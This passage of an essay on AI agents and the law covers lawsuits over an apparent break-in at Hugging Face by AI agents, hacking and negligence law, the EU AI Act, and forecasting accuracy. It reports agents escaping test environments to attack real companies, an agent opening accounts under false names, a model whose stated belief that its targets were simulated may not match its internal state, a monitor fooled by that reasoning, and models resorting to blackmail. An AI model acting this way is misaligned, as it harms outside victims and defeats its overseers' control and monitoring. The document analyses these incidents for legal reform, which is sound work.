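Civil courts offer better support for the view that existing law is enough. Amazon sued Perplexity, whose AI browser was shopping inside customers' Amazon accounts with their permission but against Amazon's wishes. The judge applied ordinary hacking law and granted a preliminary injunction, which is on hold during an appeal. Alston & Bird points out that the judge did not need to ask whether a person had directed each visit. But Amazon had explicitly told Perplexity to stop, so Perplexity knew what its software was doing, whereas nobody at OpenAI appears to have known about the Hugging Face attack while it was happening.

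On 29 September, the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law, arguing that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents", according to Lotz's *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (2026). The law applies to anyone who "knowingly" accesses a computer without permission or causes somebody else to. LASST also relies on a California statute, in force since January 2026, that bars a developer or user of AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

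The new statute prevents OpenAI from arguing that its agents acted on their own, but if the offence requires knowledge, someone still has to prove that OpenAI knew. That is presumably why LASST alleges, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, that the company already knew hundreds of its agents were out of control. The statute also refers to harm "to the plaintiff", so LASST may have to show that it suffered harm itself.

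*California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November for public nuisance and for misleading the public about OpenAI's testing. Both claims rest on very general law, and neither requires proof that anyone meant to break into Hugging Face. According to the complaint, the attack was foreseeable, and OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing. OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has.

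If Bonta wins, it will be good evidence that old law can reach new conduct, but it is less clear how strongly a win would deter anyone. Bonta wants fines of $2,500 per violation, so OpenAI would owe $200,000 for 80 violations, but $2.5 billion if it misled a million users and each counted as a violation. He also wants an injunction, which could matter more because a court could use it to change how OpenAI tests its models.

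General laws can also reach too far, because an official who can stretch an old power to stop a dangerous model can also use it to stop a harmless one. According to Lawfare, the Trump administration used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models from the public. Alan Rozenshtein, an editor at Lawfare, argues that these controls now work as a kill switch for advanced AI and raise serious due process problems.

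### Could the model's state of mind count?

A legislature might fill the gap in hacking law by attributing a model's "knowledge" to the company, much as courts do with a senior manager's. Anthropic's investigation shows how difficult that would be. The table shows what three Anthropic models wrote in their working notes and how section 1 of the British Act might apply to a person who sincerely thought the same.

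| Model | What it wrote about its target | A person who thought this |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Simulated, despite strong evidence that it was real | Possibly guilty, if they had shut their eyes to the truth |
| Internal research model | Simulated, until it concluded otherwise and stopped | Probably not guilty |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company, but part of the exercise | Probably not guilty, because they thought they had permission |

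A court would have to decide whether to believe the notes. In July, Anthropic said its models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models said. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the network was real, the model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Tests of the model's internal workings "weakly suggested" that its statements sometimes did not match its internal state. A prosecutor would usually have much less than the complete access Anthropic had to its own models.

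A simpler fix is to judge developers only on whether they took reasonable steps, as in the "failure to prevent" offence that Australia is considering. Britain has used this kind of offence since 2010 against companies whose employees pay bribes. Legislators can write such a law without knowing what future agents will be able to do. They would still have to define harmful conduct, and courts would have to decide which steps are reasonable.

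### Careless but not criminal

Negligence law does not require intent. In England, a claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that this caused a kind of loss that a reasonable person could have foreseen. Judges developed these principles over many decades, often by applying them to new machines.

Just before the models reached Hugging Face, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published a 130-page statement on who is liable when AI causes harm. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) dates it to 7 July 2026. The Taskforce is a government-backed panel chaired by Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of England's most senior judges. According to Burges Salmon, the statement concerns private law and harm that nobody caused deliberately. The Law Gazette reports that the Taskforce found no conceptual reason why negligence could not apply to AI,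 but knew of no court that had applied it to AI.

The Taskforce defined AI as technology that is autonomous, which suits agents well. CMS's *How should the law respond when AI causes harm?* (2026) lists the features the Taskforce had in mind: an unpredictable link between input and output, opaque reasoning and limited control by the user. None of these depends on a particular kind of software. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports the Taskforce's view that the more a system can do without people, the more likely it is that the developer will be liable.

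The main uncertainty is what developers can foresee. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports that the Taskforce thought developers of general-purpose models would not usually be liable for unforeseeable harm further down the supply chain. A developer might argue that nobody can foresee what an agent will do, because it works out its own route to a goal.

The House of Lords decision in *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963) answers part of that argument. Workmen left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole, and a boy knocked one in. It exploded and burned him badly. The court accepted that nobody could have expected an explosion, but held the employer liable because burns from a lamp were foreseeable. By the same reasoning, the victim of a break-in by an AI agent would not have to show that the developer could have predicted each step. Showing that some kind of break-in was foreseeable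 would probably be enough.

By July 2026 there was a fair amount of evidence that it was. The benchmark OpenAI was using came with a research paper, published in May and co-written by OpenAI staff. In *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, seldo points out that the paper described agents straying from the weakness they were supposed to attack. One model completed 210 exercises, but 90 did not count because it had used a different flaw. Cheating within an exercise is much milder than attacking an unconnected company, so the paper alone would not settle the matter. The internet access OpenAI's staff saw in late May is better evidence.

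Foreseeability would be harder to show for Anthropic's January incident. AISI also wrote that its agents acted "to an extent and severity we did not anticipate", and that it had not previously been clear that agents needed to be told to stay away from outsiders. Mishcon de Reya expects the next organisation in this position to find it harder to claim ignorance.

A claimant who can prove carelessness may still lose. English courts rarely compensate purely financial loss between strangers, and much of the cost of a break-in is what the victim spends on investigating and repairing it. A near miss is also not grounds for a negligence claim, and AISI found no real-world harm, so probably nobody could sue over the 19 actions.

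Causation could also become a problem. In AISI's tests, an agent left messages that later agents found and used. Suppose one company's agent posts a stolen password on a public website, and another company's agent uses it to delete a hospital's records. The hospital might struggle to show which company caused the loss. Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting of the Taskforce's statement, considers the causation gap more theoretical than real, because courts have coped with hard cases such as cancers caused by asbestos from several employers. Mishcon de Reya notes that the final statement also discusses "material contribution", an approach that can make a defendant liable for contributing to a harm that had several causes. Lavy may well be right, but judges took decades to settle the asbestos cases.

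### Products, contracts and principals

Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective products even if they were careful but, as Lavy told the Law Gazette, it doesn't apply to pure software. If a bug makes the grocery robot run over a pedestrian, the victim can claim against the manufacturer because the robot is a product, but if the same software runs on a server and empties the victim's bank account, the victim has no claim under the Act. The Law Commission, the official body that recommends law reform in England and Wales, plans a project on product liability that will partly cover AI.

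Adding the word "software" would help only some victims. The EU's revised directive does this for products sold from 9 December 2026, but only individuals can claim under it, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not. The model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face was also never on the market. It is unclear when an agent is "defective", since the models in these tests were good at hacking, as intended.

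Under the law of agency, an agent, such as an estate agent, acts for a principal, who is bound by what the agent does within their authority. An AI agent cannot be an agent in this sense because it is not a legal person. For the same reason, according to Stevens & Bolton, nobody can be vicariously liable for it as an employer is for an employee. Pinsent Masons adds that an employer can still be liable for an employee who uses AI carelessly.

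Although AI agents are not legal persons, courts can usually treat the software as a tool of whoever runs it, so the shop in Leeds would owe rent for its agent's servers. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports that the Taskforce expects contracts to be the main way of allocating liability for AI. That suits companies that can negotiate terms with each other, but it does little for third parties, and most of the victims in 2026 had never agreed to let these agents access their systems.

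One of AISI's agents opened accounts under invented names on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and GitHub confirmed that some of the agent's activity broke its terms of service. It is unclear who had accepted those terms, because AISI had not asked for the accounts, the named users did not exist, and the agent could not make a contract. GitHub could remove the material without settling that question, but a company that wanted compensation might have to settle it.

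### Agents under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is much newer than these laws and was written for AI, but its drafters did not have agents in mind. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt conclude in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that most agents count as "AI systems" under the Act. Being an AI system brings few duties by itself, because most of the Act's duties apply only to systems whose intended use makes them high-risk.

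The European Commission's draft guidelines, published in May 2026, narrow this gap. They treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider clearly rules out high-risk uses in all its instructions and contracts. A disclaimer in the small print isn't enough if the rest of the material shows that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. But the EU has postponed the high-risk duties until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

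Those duties include human oversight, which requires a means of stopping the system. Gardhouse and Oueslati, writing for Tech Policy Press, object that this requirement treats stopping an agent as simple. An agent may have made payments or signed contracts that nobody can undo, and there may be no safe state to return it to. They also think the Act relies too much on people paying attention and too little on automatic logs and alarms.

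The 2026 incidents support the second criticism more clearly than the first. AISI stopped its agents within about an hour of noticing a problem, so halting them was not difficult. But the agents had been misbehaving since 25 July, and nobody noticed until 28 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, eight days after its agents first got into Hugging Face's servers. Cohen and colleagues cite about 17,000 actions in under two days, or roughly six a minute, which is too many for a person to check as they happen. Automatic alarms do not fully solve this problem either. Anthropic found that one of its newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the network as simulated.

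The Act works better at the level of the underlying model. A voluntary code of practice for the most powerful models, published in July 2025, requires companies that follow it to assess four risks, including loss of control and hacking, and to test how a model behaves as an agent. The code listed both main hazards in the Hugging Face incident a year before it happened.

### Defining an agent

Some critics think the trouble starts with definitions. Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compare how eleven laws, guidelines and other documents describe agentic AI, and find the same four mistakes in many of them:

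- describing software as if it reasoned and judged like a person
- reserving the word "agentic" for groups of agents
- treating autonomy as a matter of degree, when an agent differs in kind from a chatbot because it acts in a repeating loop with access to tools
- claiming that agents learn from experience, when the underlying model usually stays the same and only looks up stored text.

The Hugging Face and Anthropic incidents support their objection to the group definition. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees privacy in EU institutions, uses "agentic AI" for a system that coordinates several agents. That definition would cover the Hugging Face incident, in which hundreds of agents worked together. It would exclude all four of Anthropic's incidents, because a single model was working alone in each run, so a law based on it would not have covered Mythos 5.

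Osmond and Jego want regulators to concentrate on what developers control, such as an agent's instructions, the tools it may use and the barriers around it. This is sensible, because an inspector can check these without a theory of machine minds. But they go too far in claiming that these limits strictly bound what an agent does. OpenAI had not given its agents internet access, and the agents got it anyway. Osmond and Jego could reply that the barriers must have been inadequate, but that is true of every escape and would not have helped anyone predict this one.

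Their criticism also matters less for existing law than it first appears. Most of the documents they examine are guidance, and they accept that no major statute has a binding definition of agentic AI. Hacking law and negligence law apply to an agent whether or not anyone has defined "agent". Definitions will matter if legislators write duties specifically for agents, which several governments are considering.

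### Had anyone seen the problem?

Earlier reviewers had named most of these legal problems. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), published a year before the incidents, has separate sections on autonomy, causation, the mental element and who might be liable, and it discusses agents that carry out long tasks with little human input. It also describes an experiment in which a developer put 16 models in a simulated company, and some of the models resorted to blackmail even after being told not to. Wiggin's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI and the law* highlights the Commission's warning about "liability gaps", where no person or company is liable for what an AI system does. Good Ancestors raised the same problem with Australian cybercrime offences a few weeks later.

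Scholars had written about AI agents and the law even earlier. Samir Chopra and Laurence White published *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* in 2011. In a 2024 article, *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argued that courts should judge the people behind AI systems by objective standards of care.

The reviewers foresaw the legal difficulty better than the setting in which it would arise. Lavy told the Law Gazette that in practice "there's a user, someone who has decided to deploy AI", and the Law Commission's example is an agent that books a holiday for a customer. In 2026 the agents misbehaved during tests that involved no customer, some of which were a government institute's checks for danger.

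The Law Commission meant its paper to start a discussion and made no proposals for reform. Such a warning can still have legal effect even if no legislator acts on it, because negligence depends partly on what was already known. A business damaged by an agent in 2027 could cite the paper and the three organisations' incident reports as evidence that the developer should have expected the damage.

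## Can forecasts supply the missing hazards?

The Law Commission could write about AI agents in 2025 because companies were already selling early ones. Reviewers who want to look further ahead need someone to tell them what to expect. The inventors of gene drives told lawyers what to expect in 2014, but AI developers often don't know what their next model will be able to do. A government can ask forecasters instead, and enough of their predictions can now be checked to judge how accurate they are.

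### The tournament of 2022

Between June and October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a forecasting contest on threats to humanity. According to FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part. Some were specialists in fields such as AI, climate or nuclear weapons, and the others were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier contests.

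By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Four were about how well AI systems would do on particular tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| What AI systems achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Their score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
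| Their score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Their score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

A 9% forecast is not necessarily a mistake if the event happens. But the superforecasters' figures would put the chance of all four results at about 3 in 100,000 if the results were independent. Because the same progress in language models raised all the scores, the results were not independent, and this looks more like one large mistake than four separate ones.

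The forecasters also overestimated new technology in at least one case. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

Individual forecasters did no better than a simple formula that continued the existing trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but still didn't beat the formula. FRI also found no link between people's accuracy on these questions and how likely they thought a catastrophe was by 2100. A government therefore can't use scores on short-term questions to decide whose warnings about extreme risks to believe.

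### Later forecasts

Forecasters who follow AI closely have done better over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* evaluated forecasts from 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for the best model's score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40% by the end of 2025, and the actual score was 40.7%. They slightly overestimated progress on a test of software repairs.

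The forecasters' largest error on these tests was in hacking, which matters more to a lawyer than mathematics does. They expected a score of 62% on Cybench, a set of professional cybersecurity exercises, but the actual score was 82%. Some had assumed that companies would be reluctant to publish high scores.

Forecasts about unsolved mathematics were much less accurate. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would solve a problem like those on the Millennium Prize list in about 2054. The list has seven problems, each with a million-dollar prize. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that AI had solved the one about the equations that describe fluid flow.

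Forecasters had still not caught up. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), a report from the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI's) regular panel, puts the experts' estimate at 20% by 2030. Some panellists gave low estimates partly because the prize rules require a two-year wait, so they had to forecast the committee's decision as well as the mathematics. Rules like this do not explain all the later misses. In spring 2026 the panel forecast how long a software task, measured in hours of expert human work, AI could complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. All three groups' medians fell between three and four hours. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that a model reached three hours and six minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

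Not every forecast has underestimated AI progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, predicted faster progress than has occurred. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* put the actual pace at about 65% of the predicted one, and Todd later put it at 70–90%. An earlier Open Philanthropy check of AI questions on the forecasting site Metaculus found no evidence of bias in either direction.

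AI seems unusually hard to forecast. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on a study of about a million questions, in which group forecasts generally matched how often events happened but showed systematic bias in some highly consequential areas. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" but notes that some experts see no special problem. One reason for caution is that most recent checks cover the same few years of fast progress. Forecasters who learn to add a bit to every estimate will overshoot if progress slows.

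### That, when and how bad

A lawyer might want to know whether a capability will arrive, when it will arrive, or what harm it will do. Forecasters have been much better at predicting whether a capability will arrive than at predicting its timing or harm, and lawyers often need only the first prediction for their analysis.

*What 2026 Looks Like*, an essay from August 2021, predicted that programs that continue a piece of text would become chatbots, then write notes to themselves, then act as agents. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that the essay's technical predictions held up. In March 2025, Todd likewise called agents "the next stage of scaling", but his figures for what AI would achieve by the end of 2026 were too low.

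A lawyer reading the 2021 essay could have found a gap in the Computer Misuse Act without knowing when AI agents would arrive. She would only have had to accept that programs would some day pursue goals by routes of their own choosing. If such a program got into a stranger's server and nobody involved had the guilty mind that section 1 requires, nobody would have committed the section 1 offence. Mishcon de Reya described this gap five years later. The lawyer would have reached the same answer whether she expected agents in 2024 or 2044, because nothing in section 1 depends on the date.

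Telling ministers how urgent a problem is requires a date, though only a rough one. If an amendment takes three years, they need to know whether there is a fair chance of trouble within that time. Even that is hard to judge when forecasts move so much. According to *AI 2027 tracker*, in early 2026 one of the main forecasters behind the AI 2027 scenario moved his median date for AI that automates coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November the AI Futures Project was announcing that an "intelligence explosion" looked likely in 2027 after all. Parliaments can't reschedule their bills every quarter, but they can write duties that begin when a specified event occurs, whatever the year, as California did with its computing threshold.

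Harm is the hardest of the three to forecast, because it depends on what people do with a capability and how others respond. *What 2026 Looks Like* predicted a big surge in AI propaganda, and its author later said that it had not happened to the extent he had feared. The 421 forecasters erred in the other direction, giving only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from "medium" to "high" in 2025, which it did. A reviewer therefore can't correct harm forecasts by always adjusting them in the same direction.

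The Forecasting Research Institute now asks its panel about deaths and cybercrime losses, but it will take years to learn how accurate the answers are. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that people who are good at short-range, precise questions may be poor at long-range, vague ones. These limits matter most when lawmakers have to choose a number. The lawyer doesn't need a harm forecast to find the gap in section 1, but she does need some idea of the damage to set a sensible fine.

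### Who writes the list?

Forecasters need questions that someone else has already thought of. In the tournament, they assigned probabilities to outcomes that the organisers had already described in 172 questions. Finding good questions is separate work, and the Forecasting Research Institute spent from May 2022 to October 2023 working on a method for generating them, using risks from advanced AI as its case study.

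Horizon scanning is closer to what a gap analysis needs, because experts produce the list themselves. Since 2009, the conservation scientist William Sutherland has led a yearly scan for little-known developments that might affect wildlife. For *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*, 26 panellists scored 96 suggestions, discussed the best 35 at a workshop and chose 15.

This scan is one of the few that its organisers have gone back to check. Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2019), in *Ten years on*, looked at how the first 15 topics had developed in the scientific literature and the news:

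- five had widespread effects, including microplastic pollution
- six had moderate effects
- one had little effect
- three had not emerged.

Eleven out of fifteen is a good score for topics that most conservationists had barely heard of, but the count is generous because the team assessed its own work and counted public attention as well as effects. Synthetic meat was in the top group, although no company had yet sold meat grown from cells.

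The review also covered only the topics on the list, so Sutherland and colleagues could find false alarms but not omissions. The list omitted gene drives, which Austin Burt had proposed in 2003. Its nearest topic was "artificial life". It also omitted a fungus that nearly wiped out the fire salamanders of the Netherlands. Scientists identified that fungus only in 2013, so the panel could not have named it, though a related fungus was already killing frogs around the world. The British Ecological Society's *Horizon Scanning Reveals Issues of Conservation Concern for 2010* did state at the time that the list was not meant to be exhaustive.

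The organisers of the conservation horizon scan have found that specific topics, such as lionfish invading the Atlantic, work better than vague ones. Lawyers likewise need specific facts. The scan is also cheap, and *Conservation issues on the horizon* (2019), on the Applied Ecologist's Blog, puts its budget at £9,000 a year.

Scans like this mostly pass knowledge from specialists to people in other fields. The scan for 2026 covered the unknown effects of mirror biomolecules, a year after biologists had published their warning about mirror bacteria. That delay is short compared with the years AI research took to reach the law journals that Gutierrez searched.

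### Testing for a named ability

With AI, developers can also test the model itself for dangerous capabilities. They choose a capability, such as breaking into computers, and set tasks that require it. They run the model on these tasks before release, usually with its safeguards off, and compare the result with a level they chose beforehand.

A test can give officials warning in two ways. If scores rise from one model to the next, as they did on Cybench, officials can anticipate the ability before a model has it. If a new model passes the test before release, they learn about the ability while only the developer has access to it. The lawyer can then analyze an ability known to exist, without needing a forecast.

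OpenAI's 2023 safety framework shows how much a forecast can depend on the wording of a risk threshold. A model reached "high" on biological and similar risks if it could either help an expert develop a new kind of threat or give meaningful help to anyone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course. Epoch AI reports that many forecasters considered new threats unlikely and seem to have been right, but did not expect models to help novices much. One of OpenAI's later models seems to have met that second condition.

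The test worked because someone at OpenAI had already thought of the novice. Whoever writes a test's tasks and scoring rule must have an ability in mind. A biology exam won't reveal that a model can imitate a voice. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, they were taking a hacking test that had no score for leaving the test environment, so the scores left out the most important result.

Developers can also stop testing for a hazard. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025. This may have been sensible, since fears about AI persuasion have so far been somewhat exaggerated. But a legal reviewer who used the company's list of tests as a list of hazards would have dropped persuasion too, even though no one had shown that the hazard was gone.

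Less structured exercises can reveal behaviour that nobody named in advance. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, had not expected its agents to open accounts under false names. But somebody has to read the logs and recognise that such behaviour matters. A low score is also weaker evidence of what a model can do than a high one, because a model that fails may succeed with better tools or clearer instructions.

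### False alarms and misses

Since forecasts will often be wrong, reviewers have to decide whether they would rather prepare for a hazard that never appears or fail to prepare for one that does. Acting is worthwhile on average when the probability of the hazard, multiplied by the loss that acting in time would prevent, is greater than the cost of acting.

Suppose a gap in hacking law would cost victims £20 million before parliament closed it. A legal analysis costs £100,000, so it is worth doing if the chance of the hazard is above 0.5%. A licensing scheme that would prevent the same loss costs companies £8 million, so it is worth adopting only if that chance is above 40%. A forecast of 5% would therefore justify the analysis but not the licensing scheme.

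The four AI results from the 2022 tournament were not hazards, but they show how forecasting errors of that size would affect decisions about hazards. All eight forecasts were well above 0.5%, the lowest being the superforecasters' 2.3% for the Olympiad, so a government that relied on them would have analyzed all four results. It would have legislated for at most one, because only one forecast was above 40%. Reviewers who applied a seemingly cautious cutoff of 10% to the superforecasters' figures would have kept only one of the four results.

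The calculation slightly overstates the value of legal analysis because it assumes that somebody acts on the findings. The US Department of Agriculture knew about the gap in its plant rules for two decades without closing it. The calculation also leaves out the harm done by false alarms. If each hazard has a 5% chance of appearing, about nineteen analyses in twenty will concern something that never happens, and ministers who have read many of them may ignore later ones. Reviewers can reduce this problem by saying that they expect most of the hazards not to appear, and by recommending measures that would be useful anyway, such as a list of each firm's rented servers.

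The formula is no help with the largest risks. If the loss were £1 trillion, the £8 million licensing scheme would be worthwhile at a probability of just 0.0008%, and no forecaster can tell 0.0008% from a tenth of that. Almost any rule would pass the formula's test, including rules against invented dangers. For these risks, reviewers have to rely more on whether scientists can describe a plausible mechanism, whether people could reverse the damage, and whether lawmakers could reverse the rule.
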